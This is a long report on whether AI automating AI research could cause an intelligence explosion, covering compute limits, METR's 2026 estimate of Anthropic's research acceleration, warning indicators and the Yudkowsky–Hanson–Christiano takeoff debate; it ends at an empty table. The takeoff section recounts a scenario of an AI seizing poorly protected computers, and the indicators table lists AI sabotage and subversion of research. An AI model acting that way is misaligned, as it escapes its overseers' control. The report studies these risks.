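Gundlach and colleagues' main result depends on a long extrapolation. Their LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and they extended the trend to about 10^22, a hundred thousand times as much. The study also covers progress only through 2023 and omits improvements made after the main phase of training.

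Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other methods, as university laboratories already do, so past discoveries may be a poor guide to what automated researchers would find under such a limit. But nobody has shown that equally valuable methods exist for a fixed amount of computing power.

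In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho weighs these results against evidence that software is improving perhaps tenfold a year, faster than most models of an explosion assume. That rate would imply a higher r. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, and gives about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold within a year. Davidson, who is more optimistic than Ho about overcoming the limits on compute, gives 10–40% for roughly the same outcome.

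### Better data

Ho's other explanation for fast software progress is better training data. Drawing partly on Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he points to the shift from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic (AI-generated) data. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

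In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training text from the same years, and trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, the models were very small, and Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text too.

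If data explains much of past progress, a fixed number of chips may be less of an obstacle than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Automated researchers could try thousands of ways to filter a text collection and keep whichever produced the best small model. But most of the collections in the experiment were subsets of the same web scrape, and filtering can improve a fixed supply of text only so much.

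After that point, AI systems have to produce better training data than people have. This works best where a computer can check the answer. In programming and mathematics, a system can attempt a problem many times, and software can run the code or check the proof and keep the successes for training. The system can learn from solutions better than any human example, because setting and checking a hard problem is usually easier than solving it.

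Much of AI research gives slower and less clear feedback than tasks with quick checks. Researchers may learn whether they chose a good research direction only after a large training run, and no automatic test can score the choice when they make it. Lambert (2025), in *State of play of AI progress*, describes how a small set of synthetic examples, made to teach a model to follow instructions, unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning as well. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate on tasks with quick checks before it accelerates more broadly.

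Forethought expects data limits to slow an explosion but not stop it. AI systems learned existing methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When they invent new methods, they will have no such material and will have to produce substitutes. Forethought argues that this burden is about the same at every stage, so each step takes longer but is still faster than the one before. In the earlier worked example, where each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last, making every doubling 50% longer would extend the 17 months to 26, but progress would still accelerate.

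The argument fails if the burden grows. In the same example, the acceleration would disappear if the extra work multiplied the length of each successive doubling by more than about 1.3. Forethought gives reasons to expect a steady burden, but there are no measurements above human level to test them. It also accepts that a lack of data on skills such as research judgement could delay the full automation of AI research, and therefore the start of any explosion.

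### Training runs that last for months

Training a large model can take months. According to Josephson, the final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours. Lambert quotes 16,000 chips for Llama 3, which would mean the run lasted about 80 days. If every improved AI researcher required a run like that, the generation time (one turn of the feedback loop) could hardly fall below three months, however quickly AI systems came up with ideas.

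More efficient training methods can shorten training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, needed fewer than 2.8 million chip-hours, and on less powerful chips. If the work were divided perfectly among 16,000 of those chips, it would take about a week. Cunningham and colleagues report that, over a longer period, better algorithms have made it 700 times as fast to train a model to the level of GPT-2. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't use the same gain to train a better model, and companies have usually chosen the better model.

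The other way to avoid the delay is to improve an existing model. Post-training, the stage after the main training run, includes practice on problems with checkable answers and can add abilities without repeating that run. Ho lists estimates that individual post-training techniques have usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. He also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

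Even if training runs are long, a company could therefore improve its models several times between them. It is less clear how much it could improve them before needing a new base model, because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

### An experiment on compute

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, in which staff, chips and training runs all grew together. It would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents as the extra labour. A cheaper but weaker option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

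Testing a modest increase in labour wouldn't show how much a fixed supply of chips limits progress. In the CES table, ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy research results. With 1,000 times the labour, the figures are about 5 and 32. A test would therefore need to give some teams hundreds or thousands of times as much AI labour as others, with the same chips for experiments.

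The company would then have to retrain models at several much larger sizes using the teams' best discoveries. If the gains held up, small experiments would be enough, and Whitfill and Wu's first model would be closer to the truth. If most of the gains vanished, their second model would be closer, and a fixed stock of chips would soon limit even a very large AI workforce. Only a company that can afford a frontier training run could extend the test to the largest models.

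## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Companies' internal records provide a quicker but rougher estimate of the speedup than a controlled experiment would. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. AI probably accounts for most of that acceleration. If so, it must be making the researchers' own work several times as fast, perhaps ten times.

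### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

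METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same measure under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
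| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement on Anthropic, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in the last year as they previously would have in two. The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data, and the lowest estimates from alternative analyses show almost no acceleration. It also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The data from public models alone could also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace.

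METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 probably understates Anthropic's acceleration. Neither number is a separate estimate for OpenAI or Google.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies it would have risen only about 20% without AI. AI still contributes mostly through the people who use it. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

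Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, writes that much of it had several plausible readings.

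METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

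### Better scores and other causes

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one at Anthropic. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier one, but another change of method could explain part of the recent doubling. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

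More compute could also have explained the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an early version of Mythos, suggested that the model might be larger than Anthropic's earlier trend implied, in which case progress would slow again with later models. METR, which had internal compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also estimated the speed-up at 1.86 or 4.28 times depending on the date chosen for the bend in the curve, which shows how unstable such estimates are when few models come after the bend.

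A more persistent worry is that benchmark scores overstate AI's abilities. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports on code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a trial of six models on the organisation's own work tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

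Both results concern the level of ability, whereas METR's estimate concerns its growth. If scores had always exaggerated usefulness by the same amount, the growth rate would be unaffected. The acceleration would be partly false only if the exaggeration grew after October 2025, for instance because Anthropic began to train harder for the tests in its index. The acceleration could also be understated, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum, and a saturated test can't register further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

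### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates with a three-step calculation that the required speed-up is about tenfold.

The first separates algorithms from chips. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and its "compute multipliers", the gains from better algorithms and designs. Suppose chips and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while chips still contribute one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3,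 but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

The second step is to estimate how much extra labour would make algorithms improve that much faster. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that one can partly make up for the other, which is the ρ = 0 case in the earlier table on compute and labour. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

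The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep the pace doubled. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up has risen to about ten times, though the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is a larger gain than giving every researcher nine colleagues, who would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much no matter how many people it hired.

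The estimate changes a lot with small changes in the assumptions. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, the second step uses a cube instead of a square and gives a speed-up of 8 to 27 times. If labour is a poorer substitute for compute, with ρ at −0.4, the range is about 5 to 22 times. If AI has raised the pace by a factor of only 1.4, the figure for all developers, the first two steps require about a threefold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* links a doubled pace to a speed-up of about five times, or about eight in a model from the forecasting group AI Futures. A several-fold speed-up is therefore a safer estimate than a tenfold one.

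### What the companies count

Companies also publish more direct measures of AI's role in research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% early in the year. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any error in how those models judge research would affect it.

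Leading a quarter of the work would not by itself make researchers ten times as fast. If Claude did its 26% without using any human time, and people did the other 74% at their old speed, total output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. For a tenfold speed-up, people would also have to do the work they still lead more than seven times as fast. Most of the benefit would then have to come from AI assisting with that work, which this measure doesn't capture.

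OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The type of task matters even more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

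Such uneven success limits the overall speed-up, because a project can go no faster than its slowest necessary step. A researcher who doesn't have to watch a training run overnight saves hours, but may then spend them fixing an agent's code. The success rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers hand over harder tasks as their trust grows, the rates will understate how quickly the agents are improving.

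The amount of code is a poorer measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI agents can write more code than a task needs, and when code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for programs they wouldn't have thought worth writing before.

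Employees' own estimates are higher still. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the calculated ten. The match is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR (2025) ran with the AI tools of early 2025, software developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Redwood Research had similar doubts about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain from Mythos, and thought the claim very unlikely to be true if it meant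 that employees did all their work four times as fast.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A doubled pace could be a one-time gain or the start of an acceleration that continues by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the second case "self-sustaining acceleration". They chose this term because people disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means, as two of them explain in a note for METR. They ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without faster growth in people or chips.

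The feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration if a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring, in time, more than a further 1%, because each round then adds more than the last. Suppose instead that the first 1% brings a further 0.5%, which brings another 0.25%, and so on. The total approaches 2%, so the feedback doubles the effect of every improvement that comes from new staff and new chips. This doubles the pace of progress, but the pace then settles at the new level.

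By this arithmetic, feedback half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires would keep progress at double speed. METR's lowest and highest figures, 1.3 and 3 times, would correspond to about a quarter and two-thirds of the required strength. But these fractions are only right if the feedback has had its full effect and its strength stays constant, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is growing. Feedback already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration might also have only doubled the speed so far. In the earlier example of a runaway loop, progress was still less than three times as fast after a year.

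METR's headline figure can't distinguish between these cases, because it compares one period before October 2025 with one period after it. A better test would be whether the pace rises again during 2027 while staff and compute grow at their usual rates. Even a pace that stayed at double would be informative, since according to Cotra's third step AI would have to keep adding labour to sustain it.

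The evidence so far leans towards feedback that is substantial but not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation pointed that way too, although its numbers are "very loose", according to the METR note. AI's inability to do the most important parts of model training on its own also supports this view. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted some of METR's findings, including estimates of the company's algorithmic progress, which bear on the least certain link in the feedback loop.

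## Would partial automation give warning before full automation?

AI companies are automating research one task at a time, so research should speed up noticeably before it no longer needs people. Anthropic's doubled pace may be an early warning. But much of the speed-up would come when only a few per cent of the work still needed people, which could leave little time to react. In 2026, the size of the acceleration surprised even forecasters who were watching for one.

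### One task after another

AI research includes many kinds of work, from fixing code to deciding what to study, and some are much easier to automate than others. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model reflects this by dividing intellectual work, including research, into many tasks. In the model, better algorithms and more training compute let AI do more of the tasks, and each task AI takes over speeds up research, so AI can take over the next one sooner. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would need about three years to go from doing 20% of this work, weighted by economic value, to doing all of it.

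If AI research were automated gradually, a government or a safety team would have years of accelerating progress to learn from. The record so far is consistent with this, since AI has taken over much of the coding while people still set the priorities.

A speed-up before full automation could also be dangerous in itself. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A safeguard that starts only at full automation could therefore start too late.

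### The last few per cent

The length of the warning depends on how the speed-up grows as automation spreads. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would take 100 × (1−f) days, so research would run 1/(1−f) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine.

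| Share of work automated | Researcher speed-up | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.1 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 5.5 times |

The last column uses two assumptions from Cotra's calculation: that chips and algorithms each contributed half of earlier progress, and that algorithms improve with the square root of research labour. It does not include the growing difficulty of new discoveries, which would lower the figures.

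Automating the first half of the work doubles the researchers' speed, and so does going from 98% to 99% automation. If AI took over another four percentage points of the work each month, full automation would take 25 months. After a year, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. That change would be easy to miss, since METR's estimates for Anthropic varied by much more depending on the method. On these assumptions, overall progress would not be twice as fast until the 23rd month, with less than three months left before full automation.

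The formula exaggerates the final surge unless AI is far faster than people at the tasks it takes over. If AI did those tasks ten times as fast as people, automating 90% of the work would make research about five times as fast, automating 99% would make it about nine times as fast, and full automation would make it ten times as fast.

The formula also assumes that the same people stay on the remaining tasks. Once AI writes the code, a company could move its programmers to other work. If they were good at that work and could divide it among themselves, research would speed up by more than 1/(1−f). But good programmers may be poor at choosing research directions, and adding people doesn't always speed up decisions. Automation also creates new work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers spending much more of their time reviewing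 logs of what AI systems did.

Automation probably won't advance by a fixed amount each month. One new model might automate a tenth of the work at once, and the hardest tasks might still need people for years.

### Hard tasks as weak links

Some economists expect tasks that are hard to automate, which they call "weak links", to hold growth down for a long time. Computers made arithmetic billions of times faster, but economic growth did not explode, because most other work still needed people. If AI research got stuck at 95% automation, the researchers' speed-up under the formula would be at most 20 times, however fast AI became at the automated 95%. Progress would be quick but would stop accelerating, and governments would have time to respond.

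*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. In its model of the economy, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

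Under the formula, how fast research speeds up depends on how fast it is automated. If the share of research left to people halves every six months, from 50% to 25%, then 12.5% and so on, the researchers' speed-up doubles every six months, even though some tasks always need people. These tasks stop the acceleration only if their share of the research stops shrinking.

People disagree about whether automation will stop partway. The simulation starts from complete automation of software research, so it is no evidence that AI will get that far. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether it will indirect. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

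Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the acceleration at Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. If extra AI labour has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, bottlenecks can't be so tight that more research labour hardly helps. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still take effect later, which Davidson always found the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. Partial automation could therefore warn that full automation is near, but it would be much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

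Tasks that are hard to automate could also make the warning less reliable. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost everything but depends on people for one activity, such as setting the overall direction of research. Its records would show extensive automation and little acceleration, which might look reassuring. If AI then learned to do that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the recorded level of automation barely changed.

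### The warnings of 2026

A warning can fail because it comes late, is ambiguous, or stays inside the company, or because nobody has agreed how to respond to it. All of these problems occurred in 2026.

Forecasts by the AI Futures Project show how late a warning can be. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research rapidly accelerates AI progress, and it revises its forecasts every few months. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

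By August the group had improved its model, and its forecast timelines had shortened only slightly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. METR published its assessment of Anthropic less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

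METR accepts that its central estimate could be too high, which would make the miss smaller. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, which would mean a warning of three months to more than a year and a half.

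One reason for the August forecast was ambiguous evidence. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up from AI of about four times. A METR study of software developers had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. The staff probably overestimated, while METR thought its own figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a speed-up of two times for coding, which was a reasonable compromise because both estimates were unreliable.

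Better tests might not have helped. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete about half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for the version released two and a half months earlier. But METR had few tasks long enough to test the new model well, so the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would have meant almost no progress, and the high end would have far exceeded Cotra's forecast for the whole year. After Anthropic released Mythos, Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that it was "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had started.

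Anthropic had better information than outsiders but kept much of it private. In its public risk report in August, it stated that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

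Anthropic also monitors its own research for signs of acceleration. It gave METR some of the results in a non-public document, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Sharing them with an outside reviewer is better than keeping them internal, but a reviewer who checks every few months may miss a change between reviews.

Even a clear, public warning needs an agreed response. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes figures on AI's role in its research but has proposed no levels at which those figures would trigger limits. Anthropic also has a separate threshold for a doubled pace of progress, but a threshold is much less useful if people can't agree whether it has been met. In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra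 concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already met it.

### Which indicators would move first?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far companies have automated AI research and with what effects. They count only the tests and the comparative trials as leading indicators, and warn that many of the others measure automation that has already happened. The confidentiality ratings below are theirs, and the other timings are judgements based on what each indicator measures.

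| Indicator | When it would probably move | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tests | Early | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Early | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage by AI | Measures control, not speed | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Measures control, not speed | Low to moderate |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Late | Low to moderate |
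| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Early, but unreliable | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Shortly before full automation | High |
| How researchers spend their time | As automation spreads | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | After people find the errors | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Unpredictable | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Very late for numbers | Moderate to high |
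| Division of compute between uses | As automation spreads | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | As automation spreads, but for other reasons too | Moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Before AI takes over a task | Moderate to high |

Test scores would rise first, but the tests mostly cover software engineering and are a poor guide to the final stage of automation. Trials comparing AI working alone with AI working alongside people could reveal more. If AI did better alone, the people would no longer be adding anything to that task. However, such trials are slow and expensive because they need skilled researchers to do the same work as the machines.

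The best early sign of the final stage of automation is probably a company's list of what AI may do without approval. A company has to let AI start large training runs by itself before that can become routine, and companies that use AI agents already have to decide what to permit. The list could still be misleading if human approval had become a formality. Records of AI's part in major decisions would help reveal this, and records of how researchers spend their time would show whether they had moved from doing research to checking it.

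A company might keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needed none, so people could wrongly conclude from its hiring that full automation is far off. While a few tasks still need researchers, those researchers become more valuable because the rest of the work can't proceed until they finish.

Under any measure of automation, the share of work left to people is more informative than the share automated. A rise from 98% to 99% looks tiny on a chart but halves the human share, and so doubles the researchers' speed in the simple formula. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from about 1% to 26%, which looks much larger but reduced the human-led share by only a quarter. A useful warning sign would be the time the human share takes to halve, and whether that time is getting shorter.

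The public would see little of this, because companies have the most reason to hide the indicators that track the final stage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry. They also want outsiders to check the numbers, since a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. But combined figures could hide an acceleration at a single company. METR's estimate for all developers combined, for example, was well below its estimate for Anthropic.

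## How likely is a sudden jump, compared with continuous progress?

A sudden break from the trend of AI progress looks unlikely, but a steep, continuous rise has already begun. People who follow it closely disagree about how much steeper it will get, and their estimates of the chance of a runaway acceleration before 2029 range from about 10% to more than 50%. The debate started almost twenty years before METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic, and the early positions still shape the forecasts.

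### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate about the future of AI between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on its dangers. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people's inventions building on each other over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario people in the debate called a fast "local" takeoff.

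*Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares self-improvement to investing. Someone who spends the interest on a bond receives the same sum every year, while someone who reinvests it receives a growing sum. Human researchers are like the first investor, because their brains stay the same however much they discover. An AI that improves AI is like the second. Yudkowsky thought this loop would either run out of improvements quickly or go "FOOM", his word for an extremely fast rise. A smooth, gentle rise would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

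He also listed ways progress could jump. A slowly improving system might take over poorly protected computers or rent more computers, and every later improvement would then run on far more hardware. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction starts. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different achievements, which he took as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold. He also expected a discontinuity when AI learned to do AI theory as human researchers do.

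The growth equation supports part of this argument, because r (the returns to research effort) would equal exactly 1 only by coincidence. But progress can still start slowly when r is above 1. In the earlier worked example, it took 17 months to become ten times as fast. Yudkowsky declined to calculate a speed, so a government can't use his argument to judge whether it would have days or years.

Hanson replied that a local takeoff needs too many unusual things to happen together. In his summary, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, a small team would have to find a powerful set of innovations in AI design before anyone else, keep it secret, and then out-innovate the whole world economy within days or months. Hanson compared this to a super-villain comic book plot. He thought 60 years of AI research had shown that high-level design matters only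 modestly, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. He also thought humans had outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture, so the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence about brain design.

In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than one per cent. He argued that technical advances rarely come in very large steps, rarely improve abilities broadly, and rarely stay secret inside one project for long, and the scenario requires an advance that does all three.

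Hanson's 2022 post *Foom Update*, on Overcoming Bias, argued that the newest AI systems did "basically zero" self-improvement and that the best was not much better than its closest rivals. The first observation is out of date, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. The second still holds for public models. At the end of July 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less than one point apart on Epoch AI's general capability index, a gap too small for the index to reliably detect.

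Whether AI advances through many small innovations is harder to settle. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson asked for examples of single innovations that had made a large difference to AI's performance. Gundlach and colleagues later found something close to what he asked for, as two changes account for most of the efficiency gain they could explain between 2012 and 2023. However, the benefits appeared over years as training runs grew, and rival companies adopted the same methods. An innovation can therefore be large without breaking the trend or giving one team the lead that Yudkowsky imagined.

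In 2018 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, instead expected continuous change that would eventually become very fast. He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual rate, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented.

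Christiano reasoned that it's easier to build a worse version of something, and that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would have almost as much effect. He therefore expected an AI that improves itself slowly to come before one that does so quickly. Nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to this pattern he could think of. He regarded the jump from chimpanzees to humans as a poor analogy because evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas companies select their models for usefulness at every stage.

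Progress can be continuous and still very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since each point is barely higher than the next, but also very steep.

The gradual spread of AI through research work fits Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's, but it is only weak evidence against a sudden jump later. Yudkowsky has pointed out that he and Christiano both predict the near future by extending current trends, so both would expect smooth progress before any jump.

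### Breaks in the history of technology

One way to judge the chance of a sudden jump is to count how often other technologies have had one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends, including ship size, book production and the Elo ratings of chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it came. For example, if a figure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

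Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Twelve had a jump equal to more than a century of progress that also stood out clearly from a well-defined earlier trend. Ten events produced all of these larger jumps. The sizes below come from the survey, and most of the explanations come from Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Possible explanation |
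|---|---|---|---|
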